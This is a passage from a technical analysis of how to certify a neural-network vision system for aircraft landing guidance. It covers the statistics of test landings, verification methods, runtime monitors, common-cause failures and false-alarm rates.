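Because errors persist through an approach, engineers should count landings with wrong guidance, not images. If guidance is wrong on each landing with probability p, and the landings are independent, the chance of n landings with no wrong guidance is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit for p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

A success rate alone doesn't show how much evidence there is for it. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) compares a controller that lands safely 10 times out of 10 with one that does so 200 times out of 200. Both have a success rate of 100%, but the 95% upper limit for the failure probability is 26% for the first and 1.5% for the second.

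Balduzzi and colleagues calculate that collecting a million images at six a second would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view. Twenty people would then need about six weeks to label them. Each approach in their data collection lasted about 90 seconds, so 46 hours is about 1,850 approaches, which gives the limit of 1.6 in 1,000. A camera that took 30 images a second would collect a million in nine hours, but from only about 370 approaches, which would raise the limit to 8 in 1,000.

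| Severity | Objective per landing | Landings needed with no wrong guidance | Time on approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 75 hours |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 7,500 hours |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 750,000 hours |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 75 million hours |

The table uses the objectives for large aeroplanes and allots each objective in full to the estimator. Allotting only a tenth would require ten times as many test landings. A monitor that caught most of the estimator's errors would reduce the number.

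Hoeffding's inequality would be a poor choice for this calculation. It would require 15 billion landings to support 10⁻⁵ with the same confidence, because it doesn't account for how little results vary when failures are rare.

A test for the major objective would be expensive but possible. At six landings an hour, 300,000 landings take 50,000 flying hours, which ten aircraft could complete in five years if each flew 1,000 hours a year. The same fleet would need 50,000 years for the catastrophic objective.

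These numbers assume no guidance errors on any landing. If guidance were wrong on one landing, the 95% limit would rise to about 4.7 / n, and the test for the major objective would need about 474,000 landings. If the developers retrained the network to correct the error, they would have to start the test again, because retraining can change the network's output on any image.

Engineers also need an accurate reference to recognise wrong guidance. The GPS positions from the 2021 flight tests were too rough for this, and human labels can be wrong too. When Balduzzi and colleagues examined the extractor's largest apparent errors, they found one case where the network was right and the label was wrong. In a search for one bad landing in 100,000, labelling mistakes could easily outnumber the network's real errors.

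### Conditions with no data

The 3 / n rule applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Balduzzi and colleagues divided the range of possible aircraft positions into 1,000 cells to see how much of the operational design domain their data covered, and about 700 cells contained at least one image. The empty cells were mostly positions that would be dangerous to fly, such as a steep approach far to one side of the runway.

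Suppose one landing in 1,000 passes through an empty cell. Nobody has tested the network there, so a cautious analyst has to assume it fails, which adds 10⁻³ to the probability per landing. That is 100 times the major objective, and good results in the other 700 cells cannot reduce it. The developers could collect data in the empty cells, or remove them from the domain and make sure the system withholds guidance there.

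The 70% coverage figure is also generous, because one image is enough to fill a cell and the count includes training images, which are weak evidence of performance on new ones. The cells describe only the aircraft's position. Adding ten intervals each for the sun's height and direction, four seasons and three kinds of weather would produce 1.2 million cells, and Daedalean's 200,000 real images could fill at most a sixth of them. Balduzzi and colleagues call for more data from bad weather, desert surroundings and runways wider than 50 m.

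The number of runways also limits what testing can show, because even 300,000 good landings on one runway would reveal little about another. Daedalean collected its data at 14 airports. If a network performed well at 14 randomly chosen airports that it had never seen, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails at no more than 19% of all airports. Showing at the same confidence that it fails at no more than one airport in 1,000 would take good results at about 3,000 such airports.

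### The same limit in ordinary software

Butler and Finelli did similar calculations for conventional programs in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running together, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

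They then ask whether engineers could predict high reliability from the way a program improves as they fix its mistakes. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. But each remaining mistake would cause failures less often than the last, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. Developers who retrain a network after every error they find would face the same problem.

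In the same paper, Butler and Finelli quote Littlewood's view that even if a system were this reliable, nobody could confirm it in an acceptable time. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

This does not rule out a probability for advisory guidance. Butler and Finelli's argument concerns failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the objective for major failure conditions is 100 times less strict. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He adds that where they can measure it, engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. A landing estimator suits measurement better than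 most software, because each landing is a short, separate trial with a clear result.

### Simulated landings

Butler and Finelli find one exception to their conclusion. A system that receives only one input a day could be tested to 10⁻⁹ in little more than a year, if each test took a tenth of a second. They set this case aside because real-time systems receive inputs much faster. But a landing estimator comes close to this case if a whole approach counts as one input. If a computer needs ten seconds to draw the images for an approach and run the system on them, ten thousand computers could simulate three billion landings in five weeks.

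Such a test would measure how often the guidance is wrong in the simulator. In the validation results above, the median error was 0.1° on synthetic images and 0.4° on real ones. Some of the difference may come from human labelling mistakes, which synthetic images do not have. If the rest comes from the synthetic scenery being simpler, the failure rate in the simulator would be lower than the real one.

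*ScenicProver* (2025) presents a framework that uses simulations to calculate a lower bound on the probability that a system with learned components meets its requirements. In its drone example, one parameter is a 0.3 m limit on sensor error in rated conditions. For a landing system, the corresponding parameter would be a limit on the extractor's error, which engineers would still have to establish from real images.

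### Evidence from before the test

A Bayesian analysis combines test results with what engineers believed before the test. In the simplest version, that prior belief counts as a number of earlier landings without wrong guidance. If the test has 1,850 landings and the objective is 10⁻⁵, the prior belief must count as about 298,000 more, so nearly all of the support for the claim would come from it. Service experience with the same network might justify that belief, but experience with an earlier version would be weaker evidence, because retraining could have introduced errors on other runways.

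Engineers can also examine which parts of an image the network uses. Balduzzi and colleagues blurred one small square of an image at a time and measured how much the calculated position changed. The network was most sensitive to the runway's corners and edges and to the horizon. Blurring the whole runway nearly always caused larger errors than blurring the background, but on one approach the network relied less on the runway's corners and more on the surroundings as the aircraft got closer. These tests can expose a network that relies on the wrong features, but an analyst cannot convert their results into a number of additional test landings. Balduzzi and colleagues say that such methods cannot provide certainty about performance on new data.

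### Formal and probabilistic verification

Formal verification avoids sampling by proving that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a specified set. Probabilistic versions also take a distribution of inputs and calculate lower and upper bounds on the probability that the output is safe.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) applies this to a network that controls a simulated rocket landing on a platform at sea. The network has nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons. One property requires at least one of two steering outputs to be positive when the rocket is tilted by 6° to 20°. The method produced narrower limits than the two earlier methods it was compared with.

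The runway extractor is far larger. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, and Daedalean's sample requirements allow up to 50 layers. Even with a fast enough method, engineers would have to specify the set of inputs. They can do this for a rocket by stating a range of angles, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show a runway in haze.

Engineers can still prove narrower statements about an image network. For one image, they might prove that changing the brightness by up to 10% never moves the estimated angle by more than 0.2°. This covers more brightness levels than any test could, but only for that image. Proofs for 10,000 images would cover only small variations on those scenes, so engineers would still need independent landings to estimate how often the aircraft will encounter a scene for which the network's estimate is wrong.

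## What does a monitor add, and when does it fail with the network?

A monitor checks the estimator during flight and withdraws or flags its output if a check fails. It does not make the network more accurate, but it turns some wrong guidance into lost guidance, which is much less severe if the system announces it. How much safer this makes the aircraft depends on the following probability:

Probability of undetected erroneous guidance = probability that (the error exceeds the alert limit AND the monitor gives no alert)

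Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, take this definition from satellite navigation, where engineers call the event hazardous misleading information. The alert limit is the largest error that is tolerable without a warning. The table shows invented results for ten million landings:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Error beyond the alert limit | 999 | 1 |
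| Error within the alert limit | 40,000 | 9,959,000 |

The fault tree uses the figure in the top right cell, one landing in ten million. The monitor's overall accuracy can't replace that figure. Wrong guidance is so rare that a broken monitor that never gave an alert would be right on 99.99% of landings, while this monitor responds correctly on 99.6%.

### The AND gate with and without a shared cause

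In the fault tree, an AND gate joins wrong guidance to a missing alert. The estimator in the table is wrong on one landing in 10,000, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those errors. If the two events are independent, the result is:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per landing

Now suppose that 1% of the estimator's errors have a cause that also defeats the monitor. The monitor misses all of these and one in 1,000 of the rest:

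10⁻⁴ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per landing

The probability is now eleven times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Even if the monitor missed just one in a million of the other errors, the total would fall only to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶.

| Objective per landing | Independent | 1% of errors also defeat the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Major, 10⁻⁵ | Met | Met |
| Hazardous, 10⁻⁷ | Just met | Exceeded by a factor of 11 |
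| Catastrophic, 10⁻⁹ | Exceeded by a factor of 100 | Exceeded by a factor of 1,100 |

A monitor like this could therefore support advisory use even with the shared cause, but not autonomous use.

Engineers have to measure the miss rate on landings where the estimator is really wrong, and these are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than one error in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 real errors without a miss. At one error per 10,000 landings, that would take about 30 million landings. Engineers can create artificial errors much faster, but those test the monitor only on the kinds of error the engineers thought of.

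### Scores for unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution detector flags images unlike those in the training data. One common type records the network's internal values for its training images, measures how far a new image's values are from them, and gives an alert if the distance is too large. Another type uses disagreement among the members of an ensemble.

For Daedalean's system, Balduzzi and colleagues give an out-of-distribution recall of 0.964 and a precision of 0.986. Recall is the share of positive images that the detector labels as positive, and precision is the share of images labelled positive that really are. What the figures mean for safety depends on which class counts as positive:

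| | "Unfamiliar" is positive | "Familiar" is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of 0.964 | The detector misses 3.6% of unfamiliar images | The detector rejects 3.6% of familiar images |
| Precision of 0.986 | 1.4% of its alerts are false | 1.4% of the images it accepts are unfamiliar |

The same 3.6% is a rate of missed detections in one case and of false alarms in the other. The fault tree needs the monitor's miss rate for guidance errors, which neither figure provides, because the network may read an unfamiliar runway correctly or misread an ordinary one. Suppose 600 of 1,000 guidance errors come from unfamiliar scenes and 400 from ordinary-looking ones. A detector that misses 3.6% of unfamiliar scenes would miss about 22 of the 600 errors but nearly all of the 400, so its miss rate for guidance errors would be more than 40%.

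Precision also depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images. If the test had equal numbers of both kinds and "unfamiliar" is the positive class, the detector gave false alerts on about 1.4% of familiar images. If only one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar in service, the detector's precision falls to about 7%.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) base a monitor on what the network has found in the image. Their network divides a cropped image into 256 patches and represents each as a list of 384 numbers. They approximate each list as a weighted sum of at most eight recurring patterns, called atoms, from a learned set of 512.

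The images came from four sources, a mix of simulators and satellite maps. Atoms active about equally often in all four count as content, such as runway edges and threshold markings. The others count as style, such as one source's colours or textures. The monitor rejects an image if too few useful atoms are active in it.

Using 34 of the 512 atoms, the monitor achieved an AUROC of 0.96 in separating ordinary crops containing the runway from crops of the same images with all four runway corners outside the frame. A random crop with the runway scored higher than a random crop without it 96% of the time. The test therefore measured how well the monitor detects that the runway is missing, not whether it detects that the network has misread a runway in plain view. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so it does not give the miss rate at any one of them.

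The study also measured how much each network's output relies on content atoms. The share was 82% for a network that started from pretrained weights and 80% for one trained from scratch, a difference too small to be meaningful. But the pretrained network had a median error of 1.9 pixels and the other had 3.2, so the measure did not show which network was more accurate. It may help a reviewer find a network that relies on the wrong features, but it cannot provide a probability for the fault tree.

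### Consistency with the filter

A consistency test compares each measurement with the Kalman filter's prediction and divides the difference by the spread that their uncertainties would explain:

Test value = (measurement − prediction) / √(P + R)

P and R are again the variances of the prediction and the measurement. With standard deviations of 2 m and 4 m, the expected spread is √(4 + 16), or about 4.5 m. If the predicted height is 100 m, a measurement of 106 m gives a test value of 1.3, which is unremarkable. A measurement of 125 m gives 5.6, so the monitor would reject it.

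This test detects sudden jumps but not errors present from the start. If the network places the aircraft 15 m too high in every image, the filter's prediction is also 15 m too high, and the two agree. The test can also miss an error that grows slowly. Suppose the error grows by 0.2 m per image at six images a second, and the filter gives each measurement a weight of 0.2. Each measurement then differs from the prediction by only about 1 m, but after ten seconds the measured height is 12 m wrong. The extractor's errors on real approaches tended to last for seconds, so this test is weakest at detecting the errors for which a monitor is most needed.

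### Predicted uncertainty

A simpler check withdraws the guidance when the network's estimate of its own uncertainty is too large. The prototype did this at Vero Beach. The check works only if the estimated uncertainty rises when the error does.

Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, tested such estimates on an Airbus dataset of more than a million real images from several airports. The images cover approaches from about 6 km out to touchdown, in daylight, at dusk and dawn, and at night. They kept a trained network fixed and added small outputs that estimate the uncertainty in the position of each runway corner, then rescaled these estimates using a separate 5% of the data. On the test images, the predicted regions contained the true corner about as often as their assigned probabilities implied.

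The estimates were less reliable once converted into aircraft positions. When the runway is far away and covers few pixels, small image errors can cause large position errors that the simplified conversion does not describe well. The conversion also assumes that the camera's optics and alignment are known exactly.

These results also leave out errors that matter for the fault tree. The calibration tests include only detections that match a labelled object, so they do not show how uncertain the network is when it finds the wrong object. Even for matched detections, knowing that a 95% region contains the true corner 95% of the time gives little information about errors that occur once in 10,000 landings.

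In fog at Charlotte airport, conditions unlike the training data, the network failed in several frames, and its predicted uncertainty did not consistently reflect the failures. Klushyn and colleagues warn that a navigation filter would then give bad measurements too much weight, and that the system needs a separate check for unfamiliar conditions. Fog is therefore a possible common cause of both inputs to the AND gate, because it can produce the error and also make the network too confident for the uncertainty check to catch it.

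### The residual test from satellite navigation

Satellite receivers can detect a faulty signal by using more satellites than they need and checking whether all the measurements fit one position. In 2025, Valentin and colleagues adapted this method, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), to runway corners. Once the solver has found the pose that best fits the corners, the software takes three more steps:

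1. It calculates where the corners should appear from that pose.
2. It divides each remaining mismatch, or residual, by the standard deviation that the network estimated, then squares the results and adds them up.
3. It gives an alert if the sum is above a threshold.

Four corners give two more coordinates than the pose needs. If the errors are normal and the standard deviations are correct, the probability that the sum exceeds a value s is e^(−s/2). A sum of 3 is unremarkable, because the probability of a larger one is 22%. The probability of a sum larger than 30 is about three in ten million, so a sum of 30 means something is probably wrong. A threshold of 23 gives a false alarm on one image in 100,000.

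(The paper's printed algorithm rejects an image when the probability density is above a threshold, which would reject the best fits. The accompanying text describes the test correctly.)

On ordinary validation images, the sums closely followed the expected distribution. Valentin and colleagues then moved the far end of the runway by 184 m in the network's output, and the resulting sums were clearly separate from the ordinary ones. This shows that the test can detect one large error of one kind, but it doesn't provide a miss rate for smaller errors or for the mix of errors the network would make in service.

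Incorrect corners still pass the test if they fit another possible pose. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the test weakens as corner errors become more correlated and fails completely when they are perfectly correlated.

### Protection levels

A position can pass the residual test and still be inaccurate, so the system also calculates a protection level in flight, which is a bound on how large the error could still be. With an alert limit of 10 m, the system may use the position if the protection level is 8 m, but must withdraw the guidance if the protection level is 14 m, even if the actual error is only 1 m.

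Bruvik and colleagues calculate this bound separately for each direction. They assume that one corner may be badly wrong while the others have only ordinary errors. They then look for the fault that moves the position furthest while adding the least to the residual:

Protection level = worst slope × largest hidden fault + k × ordinary standard deviation

The slope is the position error per unit of residual. The largest hidden fault is the largest residual that the test could miss with a permitted probability, and k sets the margin for ordinary errors.

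In their example, the total risk budget is 10⁻⁵, split equally between ordinary errors and faults. They assume a fault probability of 10⁻⁴ for each corner, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴ across the four. To stay within the budget, the test can miss at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ / (4 × 10⁻⁴), or 1.25%, of faults. With a false alarm probability of 10⁻⁵, their formulas give a largest hidden fault of about 7 standard deviations and a k of about 4.6.

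They simulated a camera approaching a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long, with errors of one pixel in each corner coordinate. At a distance of 2 km, the protection levels were:

| Direction | Position and attitude both estimated from the image | Attitude already known |
|---|---|---|
| Along the runway | More than 700 m | Less than 140 m |
| Sideways and vertical | 24 to 52 m | About 2.5 m sideways and 6 m vertically |

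An aircraft on a 3° glide path is only about 105 m high at that point, so the bounds in the middle column are too wide to be very useful. The bounds are far tighter when the attitude comes from inertial sensors, but this calculation treats that attitude as exact. An angle of 0.1° spans 3.5 m at 2 km, so even a small attitude error could account for much of the 6 m bound.

Additional points along the runway edges also help. At 1 km, the protection level along the runway fell from more than 400 m with four points to about 32 m with twenty. Discarding uncertain points, as Klushyn and colleagues do, weakens fault detection. If the attitude is known, two corners are enough to calculate a position, but the method needs at least three to check for one faulty corner.

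The bound is only as reliable as the assumed fault model. Decades of monitoring support the fault probabilities used for satellites. Bruvik and colleagues acknowledge that no comparable data exist for neural networks, and they leave measuring the 10⁻⁴ fault probability to future work. They also assume that faults in different corners are independent, although one network locates all the corners in one image.

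With four corners and an unknown attitude, the method can cover only one faulty corner at a time. If faults are independent, the probability of two or more is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. That is well below the budget of 10⁻⁵, but if it applies per landing, it is sixty times the catastrophic objective. Independence is also doubtful, because in the 2025 test a single misreading displaced the far end of the runway and made two corners wrong. If such a misreading had a probability of 10⁻⁴, it would be ten times the whole risk budget. The residual test might still detect it, as it did in 2025, but the calculated protection level would not cover it.

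### A cross-check based on reachable positions

In *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023) use geometry to correct wrong estimates instead of withdrawing them. They divide the possible aircraft positions and pitch angles into small regions. For each region, they use reachability analysis to calculate every pixel that the runway's edges could occupy.

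In flight, the software compares the camera image with each region's pixels and checks whether the remaining lines have the shape of a runway. The regions that pass form a set of possible states. A trained network separately estimates the aircraft's state from the cleaned image. The system keeps this estimate if it is inside the set and otherwise uses the centre of the set. For example, if the set allows heights from 58 to 62 m and the network estimates 75 m, the output is 60 m, which is at most 2 m wrong if the set contains the true height.

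Santa Cruz and Shoukry tested the method on black-and-white images made from event-based camera data. The guarantee depends on an ideal camera model and a known runway shape. The model includes pitch but not bank or heading, so it does not describe an aircraft pointing to one side in a crosswind. The guarantee also assumes that nothing else in the image looks like the runway or overlaps the area around its edges. A parallel runway could break that assumption, and the system might then replace a correct estimate with a wrong one without an alert.

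### Causes that defeat several checks at once

Combining checks helps if they fail for different reasons. The table shows whether each check is likely to detect an error with a given cause. These are judgements based on how each check works, not test results.

| Cause | Unfamiliar-image score | Filter test | Predicted uncertainty | Residual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun glare throughout the approach | Perhaps, if glare was rare in training | Unlikely | Perhaps, if glare was common in training | Only if the corners no longer fit |
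| Runway type missing from the training data | Perhaps | Unlikely | Unreliable | Only if the corners no longer fit |
| Camera knocked slightly out of alignment | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Only if the shift is large enough |
| Database places the whole runway in the wrong position | No | No | No | No |
| System tracks a parallel runway of the same size | No | Unlikely | No | No |

The database error escapes all four checks because the image is normal, the network reads it correctly and the runway has the right shape.

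On a large aeroplane, a single camera fault or corrupted database entry would also break the single-failure rule if it both caused a catastrophic guidance error and prevented the alert. Sun glare is harder to classify because nothing has failed in the FAA's sense. But glare that causes the error and defeats every check is still a single-member cut set in the fault tree, and it puts the aircraft in just as much danger.

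The monitoring function needs level A in autonomous use, but meeting that level does not solve this problem. The filter and residual tests are ordinary calculations that developers could write to level A under DO-178C. However, the corner positions and standard deviations they use come from the network. If the network reports standard deviations twice as large as they should be, correct code will compute a residual sum one-quarter of its proper size and miss more faults.

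A monitor that learns from images is itself a learned component, and EASA does not yet accept learned components at level A. The interpretability monitor's final step has only 34 weights, which an engineer could inspect one by one, but its inputs come from the network it monitors.

### What an independent second source would have to deliver

In the AND-gate example with a shared cause, undetected wrong guidance has a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per landing. To reduce this to 10⁻⁹, a second source of position would have to catch all but one in 1,100 of the errors that the monitor misses. It must achieve this rate on those particular errors, many of which come from glare or other difficult conditions.

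The second source therefore cannot share the network's camera, training images or runway database entry. Satellite navigation combined with a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, could avoid sharing the camera and training images, but it would still need its own verified record of the runway's location. A second camera with a differently trained network would protect against a broken lens but probably not against fog.

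The source also has to be accurate. Suppose its errors are normally distributed, the alert limit is 10 m, and designers allow one false alarm in 100,000 comparisons. The threshold must then be 4.4 standard deviations. For the monitor to miss only one in 1,100 errors, the network's error must exceed that threshold by another 3.1 standard deviations, for a total of 7.5. The source would therefore need a standard deviation of about 1.3 m to catch a 10 m error this reliably. With a standard deviation of 5 m, it could reliably catch only errors larger than about 38 m.

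A source that accurate could almost guide the landing by itself, and it has to be working whenever the aircraft uses the camera. Bruvik and colleagues see vision-based navigation as especially promising where satellite signals are missing or degraded. If satellite navigation monitors the camera, jamming removes the monitor just when the aircraft most needs the camera, and the system has to withdraw its guidance.

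### False alarms and go-arounds

In the table of ten million landings, the monitor gives forty false alerts for every real one. If each alert leads to a go-around, the aircraft abandons one good approach in 250. That rate is well below the FAA's 5% limit for Category II, but it depends on a very low false alarm rate per image.

If the residual test gives a false alarm on one image in 100,000, and the 400 or so images of an approach are independent, about 0.4% of approaches will have at least one false alarm. Small errors in the predicted uncertainty can raise this share a lot. Valentin and colleagues (2025) suggest increasing the network's standard deviations by about 20% to calibrate them fully. Without this correction, if the true errors are 20% larger than predicted, the false alarm rate rises to about 34 in 100,000 images, and about one approach in eight would have at least one.

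A stricter threshold would cause extra go-arounds for little benefit. In the protection-level example, allowing a false alarm on one image in 1,000 would reduce the largest hidden fault from about 7.0 to 5.9 standard deviations. But a third of approaches would then have at least one false alarm.

If alarms persist from image to image, they affect fewer approaches, but a second attempt is less likely to succeed. An aircraft that goes around because of a low sun will meet almost the same glare a few minutes later.
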